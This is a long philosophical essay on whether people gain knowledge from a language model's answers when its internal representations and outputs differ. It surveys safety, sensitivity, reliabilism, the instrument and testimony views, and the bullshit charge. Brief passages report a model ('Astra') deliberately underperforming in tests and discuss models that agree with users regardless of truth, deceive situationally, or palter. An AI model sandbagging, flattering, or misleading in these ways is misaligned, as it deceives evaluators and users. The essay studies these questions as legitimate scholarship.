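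Zimmerman replies that Fred is justified in the ordinary sense of the word, since almost anyone would have trusted Lucy on Helen's recommendation. But it is hard to say that he *knows*. Ana would be in the same position if a well-informed friend recommended a model that, unknown to the friend, answers yes-or-no questions at random.

The hearer must have some positive reason to accept the statement and no defeater, and must be able to doubt the speaker when the evidence warrants it. The surroundings must also be suitable. In another of Lackey's cases, Pierre arrives in Chicago and asks the nearest passerby, Zoe, for directions to the Sears Tower. Zoe knows the way and tells him, but everyone else in that part of the city is a liar or incompetent, and Pierre could just as easily have asked one of them. Lackey denies that Pierre knows where the tower is.

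Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, uses Pierre's case to argue that a reliable statement isn't enough. Suppose a website sends each question at random to one of ten models, nine of which guess. If Ana's question happens to reach the good one, she is like Pierre, although she could gain knowledge by using that model every time. Even if the other nine would also have output "Yes", she may still not know. In Graham's second case, soldiers planning a coup force every reporter but one to write that the president has been assassinated, whether or not it happens. The assassination succeeds, so all the newspapers are right. Graham thinks a man who happens to pick up the one honest paper still doesn't know, because he could easily have relied on one of the others.

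Graham also thinks that a reliable statement isn't necessary for a hearer to gain knowledge. In his example, Sally sees wild animals correctly but always lies about them, saying "deer" when she has seen a horse. A surgeon secretly alters the brain of Sally's twin, Henrietta, so that she hears "horse" whenever Sally says "deer". Henrietta ends up with true beliefs about animals although Sally's statements are false, and Graham thinks she has knowledge. An app that displayed "Yes" whenever its model output "No" could put a user in the same position. Graham therefore assesses the hearer's whole basis for the belief, which includes more than the speaker's statement. He suspects that Lackey's condition on surroundings may already commit her to something similar.

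### Reliable processes, safety and sensitivity

Epistemologists define "reliable" more exactly in several ways. Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* summarises Goldman's 1979 proposal, now called *process reliabilism*, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The process must yield a high percentage of true beliefs, but it can yield some false ones, since a justified belief can be false. For knowledge, Fricker explains, reliability concerns what would happen in other possible situations, which a percentage alone doesn't capture.

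Safety and sensitivity are two conditions of this kind. A belief is *safe* if it couldn't easily have been false. In Graham's formulation, the person forms a true belief in every nearby possible situation (one much like the actual one) in which she forms a belief on the same basis. A belief is *sensitive* if the person wouldn't have held it, on that basis, had it been false. Sensitivity therefore depends on situations in which the claim is false, even if they are very different from the actual one.

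The phrase "on the same basis" matters because a belief that could not have been false can still have an unsafe basis. In Graham's example, someone flips a coin to decide whether 14 + 27 = 41 and ends up believing that it does. The basis is unsafe because the coin could easily have led this person to a false belief about the sum. Ana's case is similar because Canberra could hardly have failed to be Australia's capital today. Even a model that answered "Yes" to every question would give her a belief that is true in all nearby situations. But that basis would be unsafe, because the same model would have given her a false belief if she had asked about Sydney.

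| Account | What it requires of Ana's "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Statement view | The answer is reliable, and she didn't find a reliable source by luck |
| Process reliabilism | A high percentage of beliefs formed this way are true |
| Safety | She couldn't easily have formed a false belief this way |
| Sensitivity | If Canberra weren't the capital, the model wouldn't have led her to believe that it was |

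These conditions all concern the relation between the facts and the belief Ana ends up with, not what the model represents. Many mechanisms could sustain that relation. One is a correct representation, which can explain why a model's answers are reliable, much as Stella's conscientiousness explains why her lessons are. Zimmerman notes that Lackey accepts something like this for people, namely that speakers who convey knowledge they lack will probably have to meet other psychological conditions, often more demanding ones.

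A correct inner state isn't enough either. Graham and Bachman describe a case from Dretske about George, who can always recognise a Medoc and knows it is a Bordeaux. He can also recognise Chianti, but he calls it a Bordeaux too because he thinks Tuscany is in southern Bordeaux. After drinking a Medoc at a party, he tells a friend he had a Bordeaux. George knows this, but Dretske thinks his friend doesn't, because George would have said the same after drinking Chianti. Ana could be in the friend's position if a model represented Canberra correctly but would also have output "Yes" for Sydney.

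### A model that reverses its representations

Consider a model that answers only yes-or-no questions. Its internal representation of the matter is right 5% of the time, and its answer reverses the representation 98% of the time, whether or not the representation is right. The answer can be true in two ways. Either the representation is right and the model doesn't reverse it, or the representation is wrong and the model does:

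0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.001 + 0.931 = 0.932

Of every 1,000 answers the model gives, 932 are true, and 931 of these are opposed cases, in which the model gives a true answer but represents it as false.

An ordinary model can have exactly the same accuracy. Its representations are right 95% of the time, and its answers follow them 98% of the time. A third model has bad representations, like the reversing model, and its answers normally follow them, like the ordinary model's. It represents Canberra's status wrongly, but when Ana asks, a single glitch reverses its output and she reads "Yes".

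| Model | Representation right | Answer follows representation | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 98% | 93.2% |
| Reversing | 5% | 2% | 93.2% |
| Glitching | 5% | 98% | 6.8% |

If 93.2% is reliable enough, Ana's belief is justified under process reliabilism with either of the first two models. Both cases can also satisfy sensitivity. If Australia had chosen another capital, the ordinary model would probably have represented "Canberra is the capital" as false and output "No". The reversing model would probably have wrongly represented the statement as true and also output "No". Bertha's reports about deer similarly vary with the animals she meets.

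The glitching model fails every test. Its answers are nearly always false, and Ana would have read "No" without the glitch. She would probably read "No" if she asked again. Yet when she reads the answer, the second and third models both represent the statement as false and output "Yes", so a researcher who examined only that one answer couldn't tell the two models apart. They differ in what they do with other questions, or with the same question on another occasion.

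The ordinary model also glitches. In one answer out of 1,000 (0.05 × 0.02), its representation is wrong and the output accidentally reverses it, which makes the answer true. If Ana receives that answer, the process she used is still right 93.2% of the time, so process reliabilism counts her belief as justified. But she was as lucky as the user of the glitching model. Safety explains why she doesn't know, since the same question could easily have produced a false answer. A high percentage of true answers therefore doesn't rule out luck in a particular case.

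### Can a reliable model be unsafe?

If a source can be accurate without being safe, perhaps no language model gives its users knowledge, however accurate it is. Pritchard (2026) defends this conclusion in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that, on every jump, nearly stops it from opening. It is statistically reliable, but few people would trust it. Similarly, someone who believes that her lottery ticket has lost just because the odds are long is very likely to be right. Pritchard denies that she knows it, since her belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. She can come to know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care to print the correct numbers.

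Pritchard thinks generative AI resembles the parachute. It usually produces accurate answers because developers train it to imitate experts' answers, but it also invents facts, and even sources to support them. When a user points out the error, it usually concedes at once. Pritchard takes this to show that it is indifferent to the truth, rather than confused or lying, so that it will "easily generate false answers too, in surprising ways". He adds that it can describe one image correctly and another wrongly when people can't tell the two apart. He concludes that nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting such a system, though people can if they combine its answers with independent support.

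If he is right, Ana doesn't know in any of the four cases, and she wouldn't know even if the model's representations matched its answer perfectly. But the argument moves from errors on some questions to a risk of error on every question. It doesn't show that a model that invents a reference for an obscure article could easily have told Ana that Canberra isn't the capital. Pritchard gives no error rates by topic, which would help show how easily the model could have erred on her question. The ready concessions are also weak evidence of indifference to truth in particular, because models sometimes abandon true claims under pressure too. One of the models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained to play historical characters failed to defend about a third of its true statements when challenged.

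Pritchard gets better support from the true answers that Dies and colleagues overturned with statements about invented places, because those answers were fragile in his sense. A prompt full of imaginary towns is a fairly remote possibility when someone asks a plain question in a new conversation, but it is closer when they ask at the end of a long conversation about a fantasy novel.

The ordinary and reversing models both give wrong answers 6.8% of the time, which could happen in two ways. If every answer carries the same random risk of error, Ana would get a false answer about seven times in 100 when repeating her question. If the errors always fall on the same questions, and hers isn't one of them, she would get "Yes" every time. Accuracy is 93.2% in both cases, but only the second gives her a safe belief. Both possibilities apply equally to the two models, so reversal by itself doesn't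 make an answer unsafe.

A belief from a fragile source can also be safe if something else would catch the source's errors. Graham and Bachman report a case from Sanford Goldberg in which Frank empties the milk carton every morning and puts it back in the fridge. His guest Mary, who doesn't know this, sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk. Frank forgot to empty it that day, but he is in the room and would have corrected her if it had been empty. Goldberg argues that Sonny knows there is milk even though Mary didn't know it when she spoke. If a second program checked every answer against an atlas and blocked the false ones, Ana's belief could be safe in the same way, whatever the first model represented.

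### What happens if the reversal stops

The reversing model has a weakness that its 93.2% conceals. If it reverses a proportion *r* of its representations, its accuracy is:

0.05 × (1 − r) + 0.95 × r = 0.05 + 0.9r

At r = 0.98 this gives an accuracy of 93.2%. If later training reduces r to 0.5, the model is right half the time, no better than guessing. If training removes the reversal altogether, accuracy falls to 5%. Developers could cause this drop by trying to make the model more honest, training it to match its outputs to its representations. The same change would raise the ordinary model's accuracy from 93.2% to 95% if its outputs came to match its representations perfectly.

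A change next month doesn't make today's answer unsafe, so it doesn't show that the reversing model gives no one knowledge. A watch can be right today even if someone drops it tomorrow. The answer's safety depends on whether the reversal could easily have been missing when Ana asked. If the company had planned to install the new version last night and postponed it only because an engineer was ill, she was lucky to get the old one. If the company tests each version on thousands of factual questions, it would notice an accuracy of 5% and keep that version from reaching users. The tests would then protect her even if no one knew how the model worked.

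The objection is stronger when it concerns the wording of the question. Reversal works on yes-or-no questions because there is only one other answer. If Ana asked the same model to *name* the capital and it represented Sydney as the answer, rejecting Sydney wouldn't determine which other city to name. The model might be reliable for "Is Canberra the capital?" but useless for "Which city is the capital?". An ordinary model that represents Canberra as the capital could answer both questions from the same representation. Although the two are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, the ordinary model should remain accurate across a wider range of situations. A correct representation therefore makes safety easier to achieve, though safety doesn't require one.

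### A model that would have given the same answer anyway

Jill's report of the orca was true but not sensitive, since she would have made it to promote her whale-watching business even if she had seen nothing. Graham and Bachman distinguish two versions of the case. In Lackey's version, as they read it, Jill speaks from her knowledge, and her commercial motive does not prompt the report. In a version by Stephen Wright, the speaker also knows, but she speaks because of the motive.

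A model that tends to agree with its users could match either version, depending on whether its "Yes" comes from a representation of Canberra as the capital or only from the suggestion in Ana's question. Either way, the answer is insensitive, because Ana would have read "Yes" even if Canberra weren't the capital.

High accuracy can hide this fault. People who ask whether a city is the capital often name the right one. Suppose they do so 93.2% of the time. A model that always outputs "Yes" will then be right 93.2% of the time, like the ordinary and reversing models. Researchers could expose the fault by asking about the wrong cities. The always-"Yes" model would be wrong about all of them, while the other two would still be right 93.2% of the time.

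The blog essay *Testimony Without a Testifier*, by sotto voce, suggests that AI answers may be like Jill's report. In its example, a model reports an "off-by-one error" on line 47 of a program, meaning that a loop runs one time too many or too few. The diagnosis sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, and the model would have given some confident diagnosis in any case.

That is a good reason not to rely on a confident tone, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is insensitive. Jill's problem is that she would have reported *an orca* without having seen one. A model is quite different from her if it would have named line 52 just as confidently had the error been there. Programmers can test this by moving the error and checking whether the model names the new line. Researchers can't change which city is Australia's capital, but they can vary the question, or train small models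 on altered texts, and see whether the answers change.

Some sources are sensitive only part of the time. In a case from Christopher Peacocke that Graham discusses, Mary sometimes looks out of the window to see whether it is raining and sometimes consults an astrological table with the curtains closed. Today she looks, sees rain and tells a friend on the phone. Peacocke and Graham deny that the friend knows it is raining, since Mary could just as easily have told her the same thing after reading the table. A model that sometimes recalls facts and sometimes guesses, in the same tone, could put its users in the friend's position.

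### Whether reliability leaves something out

Some philosophers would reject all these accounts because a person can meet their conditions without having any idea why her belief is true. Fricker calls this the leading objection to reliabilism: it doesn't require a knower to be rational or responsible in what she believes. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) applies a version of this objection to AI. It holds that models reliably pass on information whose grounds other people have already established, but that only someone with access to good reasons has knowledge in the full, reflective sense.

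This objection has little to do with mismatches, because Ana still wouldn't understand why Canberra is the capital if the model's representations and answers agreed. Hila also allows that people who can't assess a claim directly may instead assess the reliability of its source. Ana could do this whether or not the model's representations matched its answers.

Zimmerman's objection applies more directly to the opposed case. He accepts that Stella's pupils learn from her, but thinks speakers' beliefs still matter because they are ordinarily a good guide to whether what people say is reliable. Liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people like Stella, who conscientiously keep their unreliable beliefs out of what they teach. So a sensible listener is wary of anyone who doesn't believe what they are saying.

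Comparing the ordinary and reversing models shows when this advice would work for AI. Of the ordinary model's 1,000 answers, 980 agree with its representation, and 931 of those (95%) are true. Only one of the 20 answers that contradict its representation is true. For the reversing model, 95% of the answers that contradict its representation are true, but only 5% of those that agree with it are. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence that the ordinary model's answer is false, but strong evidence that the reversing model's answer is true. Zimmerman's advice is sound for models that resemble the people he describes, and researchers would have to find out whether a given model does.

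### Which answers to count

All these accounts depend on which answers we count when we measure reliability. We can describe Ana's belief as the result of trusting a language model, trusting this particular model, trusting it about capitals, or trusting it about Australia. Each description covers a different set of answers, and the sets may differ in accuracy. Process reliabilism therefore needs a way to decide which set counts, which is known as the *generality problem*.

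Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. Forty of the questions concern capitals that aren't their country's largest city, such as Canberra, Ottawa and Ankara, and the model gets only 24 of these right because it tends to favour the largest city. It is 95% reliable overall but 60% reliable on Ana's topic. The narrowest description, which covers only answers to her exact question, doesn't help. If the model always answers "Yes" to that question, it is 100% reliable, but so is a model that answers "Yes" to everything.

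The problem arises even when a model is equally good at every topic. Suppose Ana asks the ordinary model whether each city on a list of ten Australian cities, including Canberra, is the capital. The model has a 93.2% chance of answering "Yes" for Canberra and a 6.8% chance of answering "Yes" for each of the other nine, so it averages about 0.6 false "Yes" answers per list. Only about 60% of its "Yes" answers on such lists would be true, although 93.2% of all its answers would be.

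Measured accuracy also varies widely by subject. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B was about ten times as accurate on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views as on those with the fewest. Larger and newer models should do far better than this small model from 2024, but the gap shows that an overall score can be a poor guide to accuracy on a particular question.

Zimmerman raises the generality problem against Lackey's verdict on Fred. Fred's method is very unreliable if it is to trust what Lucy says about birds, but very reliable if it is to trust people on the subjects in which Helen calls them experts. Lackey needs the first description, and Zimmerman asks why anyone should prefer it. Safety has the same problem, because it depends on what Ana could easily have come to believe "on the same basis", and someone still has to say what the basis is.

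One promising approach is to group a model's answers by how it produces them. Cheang and colleagues separated wrong answers that depended on information about the subject from those that hardly did, and a similar test could separate recalled answers from guesses. If Ana's "Yes" came from recall, the relevant figure would be the model's accuracy when it recalls facts of this kind. Researchers could then have a reason to look inside the model, even though these accounts don't require it to represent the fact correctly.

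Mary's case shows the limits of this approach. When she looks out of the window, her method is excellent, but her friend still doesn't seem to know, because Mary could as easily have used the table. So it matters both which method the model used and whether it could easily have used a worse one for the same question. A model that has read thousands of texts naming Canberra would probably recall the answer every time Ana asked. Someone who asked it about the mayor of a small town might well be in the same position as Mary's friend.

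## Whether the model is a speaker or an instrument

A thermometer has no beliefs and makes no statements, yet someone who sees it read 26°C can know that the room is at 26°C. Her belief can be safe, sensitive and the result of a reliable process. If Ana can read the model's "Yes" in the same way, she can know that Canberra is the capital even if the model doesn't know it and isn't telling her so.

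### How people learn from instruments

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) sets out Ernest Sosa's account of how a person gains knowledge from an instrument such as a thermometer. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the person using it must have some basis for assuming that it is. She might have seen it give good results many times, or other people might have told her that it works.

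Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, compares Sosa's account with two others. Keith Lehrer requires the user to be able to defend her trust in the instrument against objections, but Freiman objects that Lehrer doesn't say how much she must know about its inner workings. Alan Millar appeals to people's ability to recognise what a sign indicates. On his account, a driver who sees her fuel gauge at half knows that the tank is half full, because the fuel causes the needle to point there. Freiman replies that the causal chain can't be part of her justification if she doesn't know how the gauge works. Most drivers don't know this, so their justification probably comes from the gauge's track record.

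None of these accounts requires an instrument to represent a fact in order to help people know it. Instruments normally respond to something else that varies with what people want to know. A liquid thermometer responds to the volume of the liquid, and a fuel gauge to the height of a float. People can learn the temperature or the amount of fuel because volume and float height vary with them, and they go wrong when that link fails, for instance when the car is on a steep slope. A model that represents only what most sources say about Canberra is much like these instruments.

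The absent case is like a fuel gauge stuck at half. If the tank happens to be half full, the driver has a true belief but no knowledge. In the false-explanation case, the model is like a dashboard with a good fuel gauge and a broken clock. Ana can trust the model's answers about capitals without trusting its descriptions of its own steps, just as the driver can trust the gauge as long as she doesn't rely on the clock.

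### A clock with two faults

The opposed case resembles an unusual digital clock whose internal counter is always four minutes ahead and whose display always subtracts four minutes. At 1:45 the counter holds 1:49, but the display shows 1:45, and anyone who reads it knows the time. An engineer who opened the clock would find the wrong time in the counter, but would have no reason to think the owner had been right by luck.

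A second clock also runs four minutes fast. Its display doesn't subtract anything, but a burnt-out segment in the last digit makes a 9 look like a 5. At 1:45 this clock's counter also holds 1:49, and its display also shows 1:45. At 1:44 it wrongly shows 1:46, because the same fault makes an 8 look like a 6. Someone who looks at 1:45 gets the right time by luck. As with the reversing and glitching models, the engineer couldn't distinguish the two clocks by this one reading alone.

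On Iizuka's version of Sosa's account, an instrument can give knowledge only if it has *stability*, meaning a constant relation between its output and the world. The output needn't be correct. A man who always keeps his clock ten minutes fast can read 1:55 and know that it is 1:45. Nobody could learn the time from a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

Iizuka draws a similar lesson from Graham's character Alan, a visitor from another planet. Alan unknowingly wears lenses that invert colours, and the colour words in his language are inverted too. A clear sky looks yellow to him, but he says it is "blue", and people seem able to learn its colour from him. Iizuka then imagines a visitor who sees colours inverted but uses ordinary English words, so he calls the sky "yellow". A researcher who has studied him for long enough can conclude from this that the sky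 is blue. Either the source or the listener can make the correction, provided that it is regular.

If a model is an instrument, then a probe's output and the model's answer are two readings from it. When they disagree, the user should trust whichever type of reading has been more accurate in the past. The fact that a probe measures the model's internal representations is not enough reason to trust it over the answer.

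### Reasons for denying that models testify

Ana asked a question in English and was told "Yes," which looks more like testimony than an instrument reading. But most philosophers of testimony hold that only people can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this view: a testifier must intend to give the testimony, others must be able to assess her as rational and responsible, and they must be able to trust her. Trust here means more than relying on something to work. Many philosophers, following Annette Baier, think that a machine can disappoint people but can't betray their trust as another person can.

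Even Lackey, whose statement view doesn't require a speaker to believe what she says, holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", but she thinks that a traveller who learns that a machine produced the announcement still has her original basis for believing it. Fricker therefore denies that the traveller received testimony, but not that she has good grounds for her belief about the train.

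*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) gives a more elaborate argument against assertion by machines. A cooperative speaker takes the hearer's aims properly into account and tries to get things right for her, an attitude Almotahari calls *discursive respect*. Anyone who benefits from this respect owes it in return, so if language models had it for people, people would owe it to them. People owe no such respect to present-day models, so these models don't have it and aren't cooperative speakers. In the central cases of assertion, people pass on knowledge by cooperating, so Almotahari concludes that the models can't make assertions.

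An opponent could object that travellers seem to learn the same thing in the same way from an airport loudspeaker whether a member of staff or a computer makes the announcement. Almotahari replies that if the computer's method doesn't depend on cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a different way from the human one. This reply doesn't undermine Ana's knowledge. He suggests that models might be like reliable clocks, which the philosopher Edward Craig would call *indicators* rather than *informants*. An informant tells us something, while an indicator lets us work something out by observing it. The argument against assertion also depends on the premise that we owe models no respect, which someone unsure about their moral status needn't accept.

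On the other side, *Chatting with Bots* points out that chatbots, like asserters and unlike thermometers, defend what they have said, explain it and withdraw it when someone shows that it was wrong. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn think this isn't enough to make chatbots asserters. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to complaints about its accuracy, but it doesn't assert anything, because losing credibility isn't bad *for it*. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots differ in this respect.

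Billy Wheeler proposes a test for testifiers that some machines could pass. According to Iizuka, the test is whether something can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. A model whose output always followed its internal representations would fail. Iizuka doubts that chatbots like ChatGPT can do this, but that doubt has become harder to maintain since Astra deliberately underperformed in some of OpenAI's tests. Still, an ability to deceive on some occasions doesn't show that Ana's "Yes" was testimony, just as a person who can lie also makes sounds that aren't statements.

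### A third category, or two ways of using a model

Freiman thinks that neither of the two existing categories suits beliefs like Ana's. Accounts of instruments cover signs such as a green light or a needle but don't explain much about the content of a sentence, while accounts of testimony cover sentences but assume a human source. He therefore adds a third category, *technology-based belief*, for cases in which the source isn't human and the content is in natural language. Although he criticises the older definitions as too centred on humans, he doesn't want to extend the word "testimony" to machines without qualification, because he argues that philosophers would then also have to revise what they mean by trust and responsibility.

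He also rejects the view that the answer is the testimony of everyone who wrote the training text, because those writers did not intend to tell Ana anything. Treating them as the testifiers would also draw attention away from the engineers and companies who made the system and should answer for it.

Freiman's later paper introduces the term *AI-testimony* and sets three conditions for it. The output must express a proposition, the system must generate and deliver it without another human directly involved, and it must seem to the hearer like something a person would say. Ana's "Yes" plausibly meets all three, but so would a false answer or a true one that the model had guessed. The conditions identify the kind of source she used but don't determine whether she knows. Iizuka makes a similar complaint about Freiman's account of technology-based belief, which he thinks is only a sketch and doesn't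 explain when such a belief is justified.

Iizuka keeps the two older categories, testifier and instrument, but applies them to the user's attitude instead of the source. A user who takes the output at face value regards the model as a testifier, while one who interprets it and forms some other belief regards it as an instrument. The categories are complementary because the same person can use the same model both ways. In Iizuka's example, ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A philosopher who knows this tendency can correct the word and still use the translation. People can learn a model's tendencies by repeating a question with small changes, which would be rude to do to a person, and millions of users can share what they find.

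By this test, Ana regards the model as a testifier, since she reads "Yes" and believes yes. A user who read "No" from the reversing model and concluded "yes" would be regarding it as an instrument. That conclusion would usually be wrong, because the model has already corrected the error and its answers are reliable.

The test doesn't distinguish believing what an answer means from trusting the model to try to tell the truth. Someone may take a "Yes" at face value only because she has checked hundreds of the model's answers, without thinking that it is trying to tell the truth. She believes what the word means, but she relies on the model as she would on a thermometer. It would be better to ask what she is relying on.

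*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis (2026), takes a more modest approach that leaves all the definitions unchanged. It argues that philosophers should treat AI systems *as if* they were testifiers, as scientists use analogies as models. They could then borrow ideas about when to defer to an expert without claiming that the system has intentions. This is useful as long as they keep track of where the analogy fails, such as responsibility.

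### Greco's four models

In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco names four models of how generative AI might produce or pass on knowledge, and suggests that different models may suit different technologies. The abstract doesn't define the four models, but they could apply to Ana's case roughly as follows.

| Model | How Ana would come to know | When a mismatch would matter |
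|---|---|---|
| External instrument | She reads the output as she would read a gauge | When it makes the output unstable |
| Artificial agent | The system reaches the truth through its own abilities and passes it on | When the true answer didn't come from those abilities |
| Extended agent | The system works as part of her own thinking | When her thinking, including the system, is no longer reliable |
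| Group agent | The system and various people produce the knowledge together | When nobody in the group would catch the resulting errors |

The external-instrument model fits Ana's single question best. She typed one line and read one word, so it would be odd to count the language model as part of her mind. The extended-agent model would suit someone who writes and thinks with a system all day. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) develops a similar idea, that generative technology can be part of a person's cognition despite being outside the brain and body.

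The group-agent model focuses on the people around the system. Broncano (2025) argues that the authority of such systems comes from their design, data, training and widespread use, rather than from speakers and hearers recognising one another. If so, a company's factual tests could contribute to Ana's knowledge even though she has never heard of them.

Ted Mark, at the same conference, proposed that a model's outputs are indirect reports of what some speaker would say. On his account, a user is justified in believing an answer if that speaker is an authority on the subject and has asserted it, the model reliably reports what the speaker asserts, and the user justifiably believes that it does. Users therefore seem able to meet these conditions in the substitute case, since a model that represents what geographers say about Canberra has the information needed to report it. The account is harder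 to apply to an answer that combines several texts in a new way, because there may be no assertion for the model to report.

### The assurance view and the testimony gap

Some philosophers think that treating testimony as a record or indicator misses what is special about being told something. If you read in Gretchen's diary that the bakery is closed, you have good evidence, but she hasn't told you anything. She gives you her word when she rings to tell you. On the *assurance view*, which Richard Moran and others defend, testimony gives you a reason to believe because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth, so you can hold her accountable if it is false.

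On this view, a speaker can give an assurance without believing what she says. If Gretchen tells you that the bakery is closed while believing that it is open, she is blameworthy for the mismatch, but she has still given you her word, just as an insincere promise is still a promise. If a language model can't take responsibility for anything, however, it couldn't give Ana an assurance even if its representations matched its answers.

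Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines can't testify. They start from the widely held view that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat assertion as an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim and acting consistently with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't see that this is a reason to leave, hasn't fully grasped what he said. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert or testify because they can't bear such commitments. The result is a *testimony gap*, in which people want to use a machine's outputs as reasons although no one has taken responsibility for them.

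A human can partly fill the gap by vouching for the machine. That person doesn't always need to understand how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of good judgment has found it reliable over time, so an undetected mismatch between its internal representations and its answers wouldn't necessarily make vouching improper. But if a claim turns out to be false, relying on the machine may excuse the person for making the claim without justifying it.

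Sparrow and Flenady go further and claim that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for them. One of their own examples, Brandom's parrot, makes this hard to accept. The parrot has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. It makes no judgment, but Brandom allows that we can infer from a reliable squawk that something red is in front of the parrot. Someone has to know about the correlation before she can use it, and Sparrow and Flenady hold her responsible for the belief she forms. But her responsibility for the belief doesn't show that the squawk was worthless as evidence until she accepted that responsibility.

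### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined *bullshit* as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter doesn't have to misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them, but he hides that he isn't trying to get things right. In a passage that Language Log quotes, Frankfurt says that "bullshit need not be false", so Ana's true answer could be bullshit.

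Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, because programs like it can't be concerned with truth and their designers built them to produce text that looks as if it could be true. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) observes that this charge fits naturally with the view that chatbots can't make genuine assertions. Together, the two claims might suggest that users never learn anything by taking a chatbot's word.

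In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) accepts the charge but thinks people can still learn. He first compares bullshit with a consistent lie. If a friend who always understates his sleep says that he slept three hours, anyone who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. If he had made up a number, we could infer nothing. But we can learn from bullshit when we can check it. In a gallery, a bored visitor tries to impress his companion by saying that the village in a Monet painting shows both stasis and change. She studies the painting and sees that he is right. When he later admits that he was bluffing, she still knows that the claim is true, because she has seen it for herself.

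This reply helps Ana less than it helps the woman in the gallery. Ana could check whether Canberra is the capital, but in practice she would rely on someone else's word, such as an atlas or a government website. The model would only have prompted her to look. Landes thinks that if she doesn't look, she shouldn't take the model's word for it. He says that when a model names the capital of Canada, nothing there cares whether the answer is right.

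A human bluffer's indifference to the truth matters because people's words usually stay connected to the facts only if they make some effort, and a bluffer makes none. A thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, but the way it works connects its readings to the facts. In a model, the connection could come from training. Landes infers that there is no connection from the fact that models predict the next token, which is the kind of inference that Millière and Buckner warn against. A system can have no concern for truth and still give answers that depend on the facts. The model's indifference would prevent Ana from knowing only if it meant that the answers didn't depend on the facts.

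The two senses also distinguish the opposed case from the absent case. The reversing model is like the friend who lies about his sleep, because its outputs are systematically related to what it represents. A model that guesses is like the friend who makes up a number.

How indifferent models are in the second sense is partly an empirical question. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a Bullshit Index to measure indifference to truth, and reports that training on human feedback is associated with more indifference and more *paltering*, which means making true statements that mislead. These results give users a reason to worry about answers that raters are likely to reward for being pleasant or persuasive. They are less worrying for a question about a capital, because raters can easily check the answer.

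### What the choice changes for Ana

If testimony requires a speaker with intentions or responsibilities, and the model has neither, then any knowledge Ana gets from it isn't testimonial. She could still know the capital. The transmission principle, which says that a source of testimony must know what it conveys, doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to testimony. Someone who accepts that principle and also holds that machines can't testify needs a separate argument to show that Ana doesn't know the capital.

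Whether the model is a speaker or an instrument makes more difference to the evidence Ana needs. Some philosophers let a hearer trust people by default, but Sosa allows no such default for instruments, so if the model is an instrument, Ana needs a basis for thinking that it works. Lackey requires positive reasons for accepting testimony too, so the difference is smaller on her view. A thermometer is also much easier to test than a language model. A few readings can show that a thermometer works between freezing and boiling, whereas a hundred correct answers about capitals are little evidence of how accurately a model will name village mayors.

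Ana may also bring some judgment of her own. Iizuka supposes that a model's answers are true with probability *a*, and that a user correctly accepts true answers and rejects false ones with probability *b*. The probability that an answer she accepts is true is then:

P(true | accepted) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the model is right 60% of the time and she judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers she accepts are true (0.54 ÷ 0.58). If she judges no better than chance, the share is 60%, the same as the model's own accuracy. Iizuka warns that skill at spotting human errors may not carry over to AI, which may not show the same signs when it is wrong.

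If the answer is false, whether anyone has wronged Ana depends on who, if anyone, took responsibility for it. Sanford Goldberg notes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the computer, rather than the computer itself. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to a father sending his young daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request. Nickel thinks that either people or companies are responsible for a machine's words, or nobody is. If a company told Ana that she could rely on its model for facts but had never tested whether she could, she has a complaint against the company. Her complaint is weaker if the company warned her to check every answer.

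Ana could have a complaint even when the answer is true. The man who learned about the deer from Bertha gained knowledge, but he could fairly resent her for trying to deceive him. Similarly, if a company advertised its model as reporting what it internally represents, knowing that it often doesn't, the company would mislead Ana about the product even if the answer she got about the capital of Australia was correct.

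## When the model represents one thing and its words mean another

The substitute case raises a doubt about meaning as well as knowledge. Suppose the model represents only that most sources name Canberra as the capital, and it answers Ana, "Yes, Canberra is the capital of Australia." If words mean whatever the speaker has in mind, this sentence is about what most sources say, and Ana's true belief about Australia rests on a misunderstanding.

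### How words get their meaning

Many philosophers of language hold that what a speaker's words refer to depends largely on the words' history and on how other people use them, so her inner state does not settle it. This view is called *externalism*. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate it with a logic student called Luke. He has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano describes Gödel instead. But when Luke texts a friend that Peano proved the result, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

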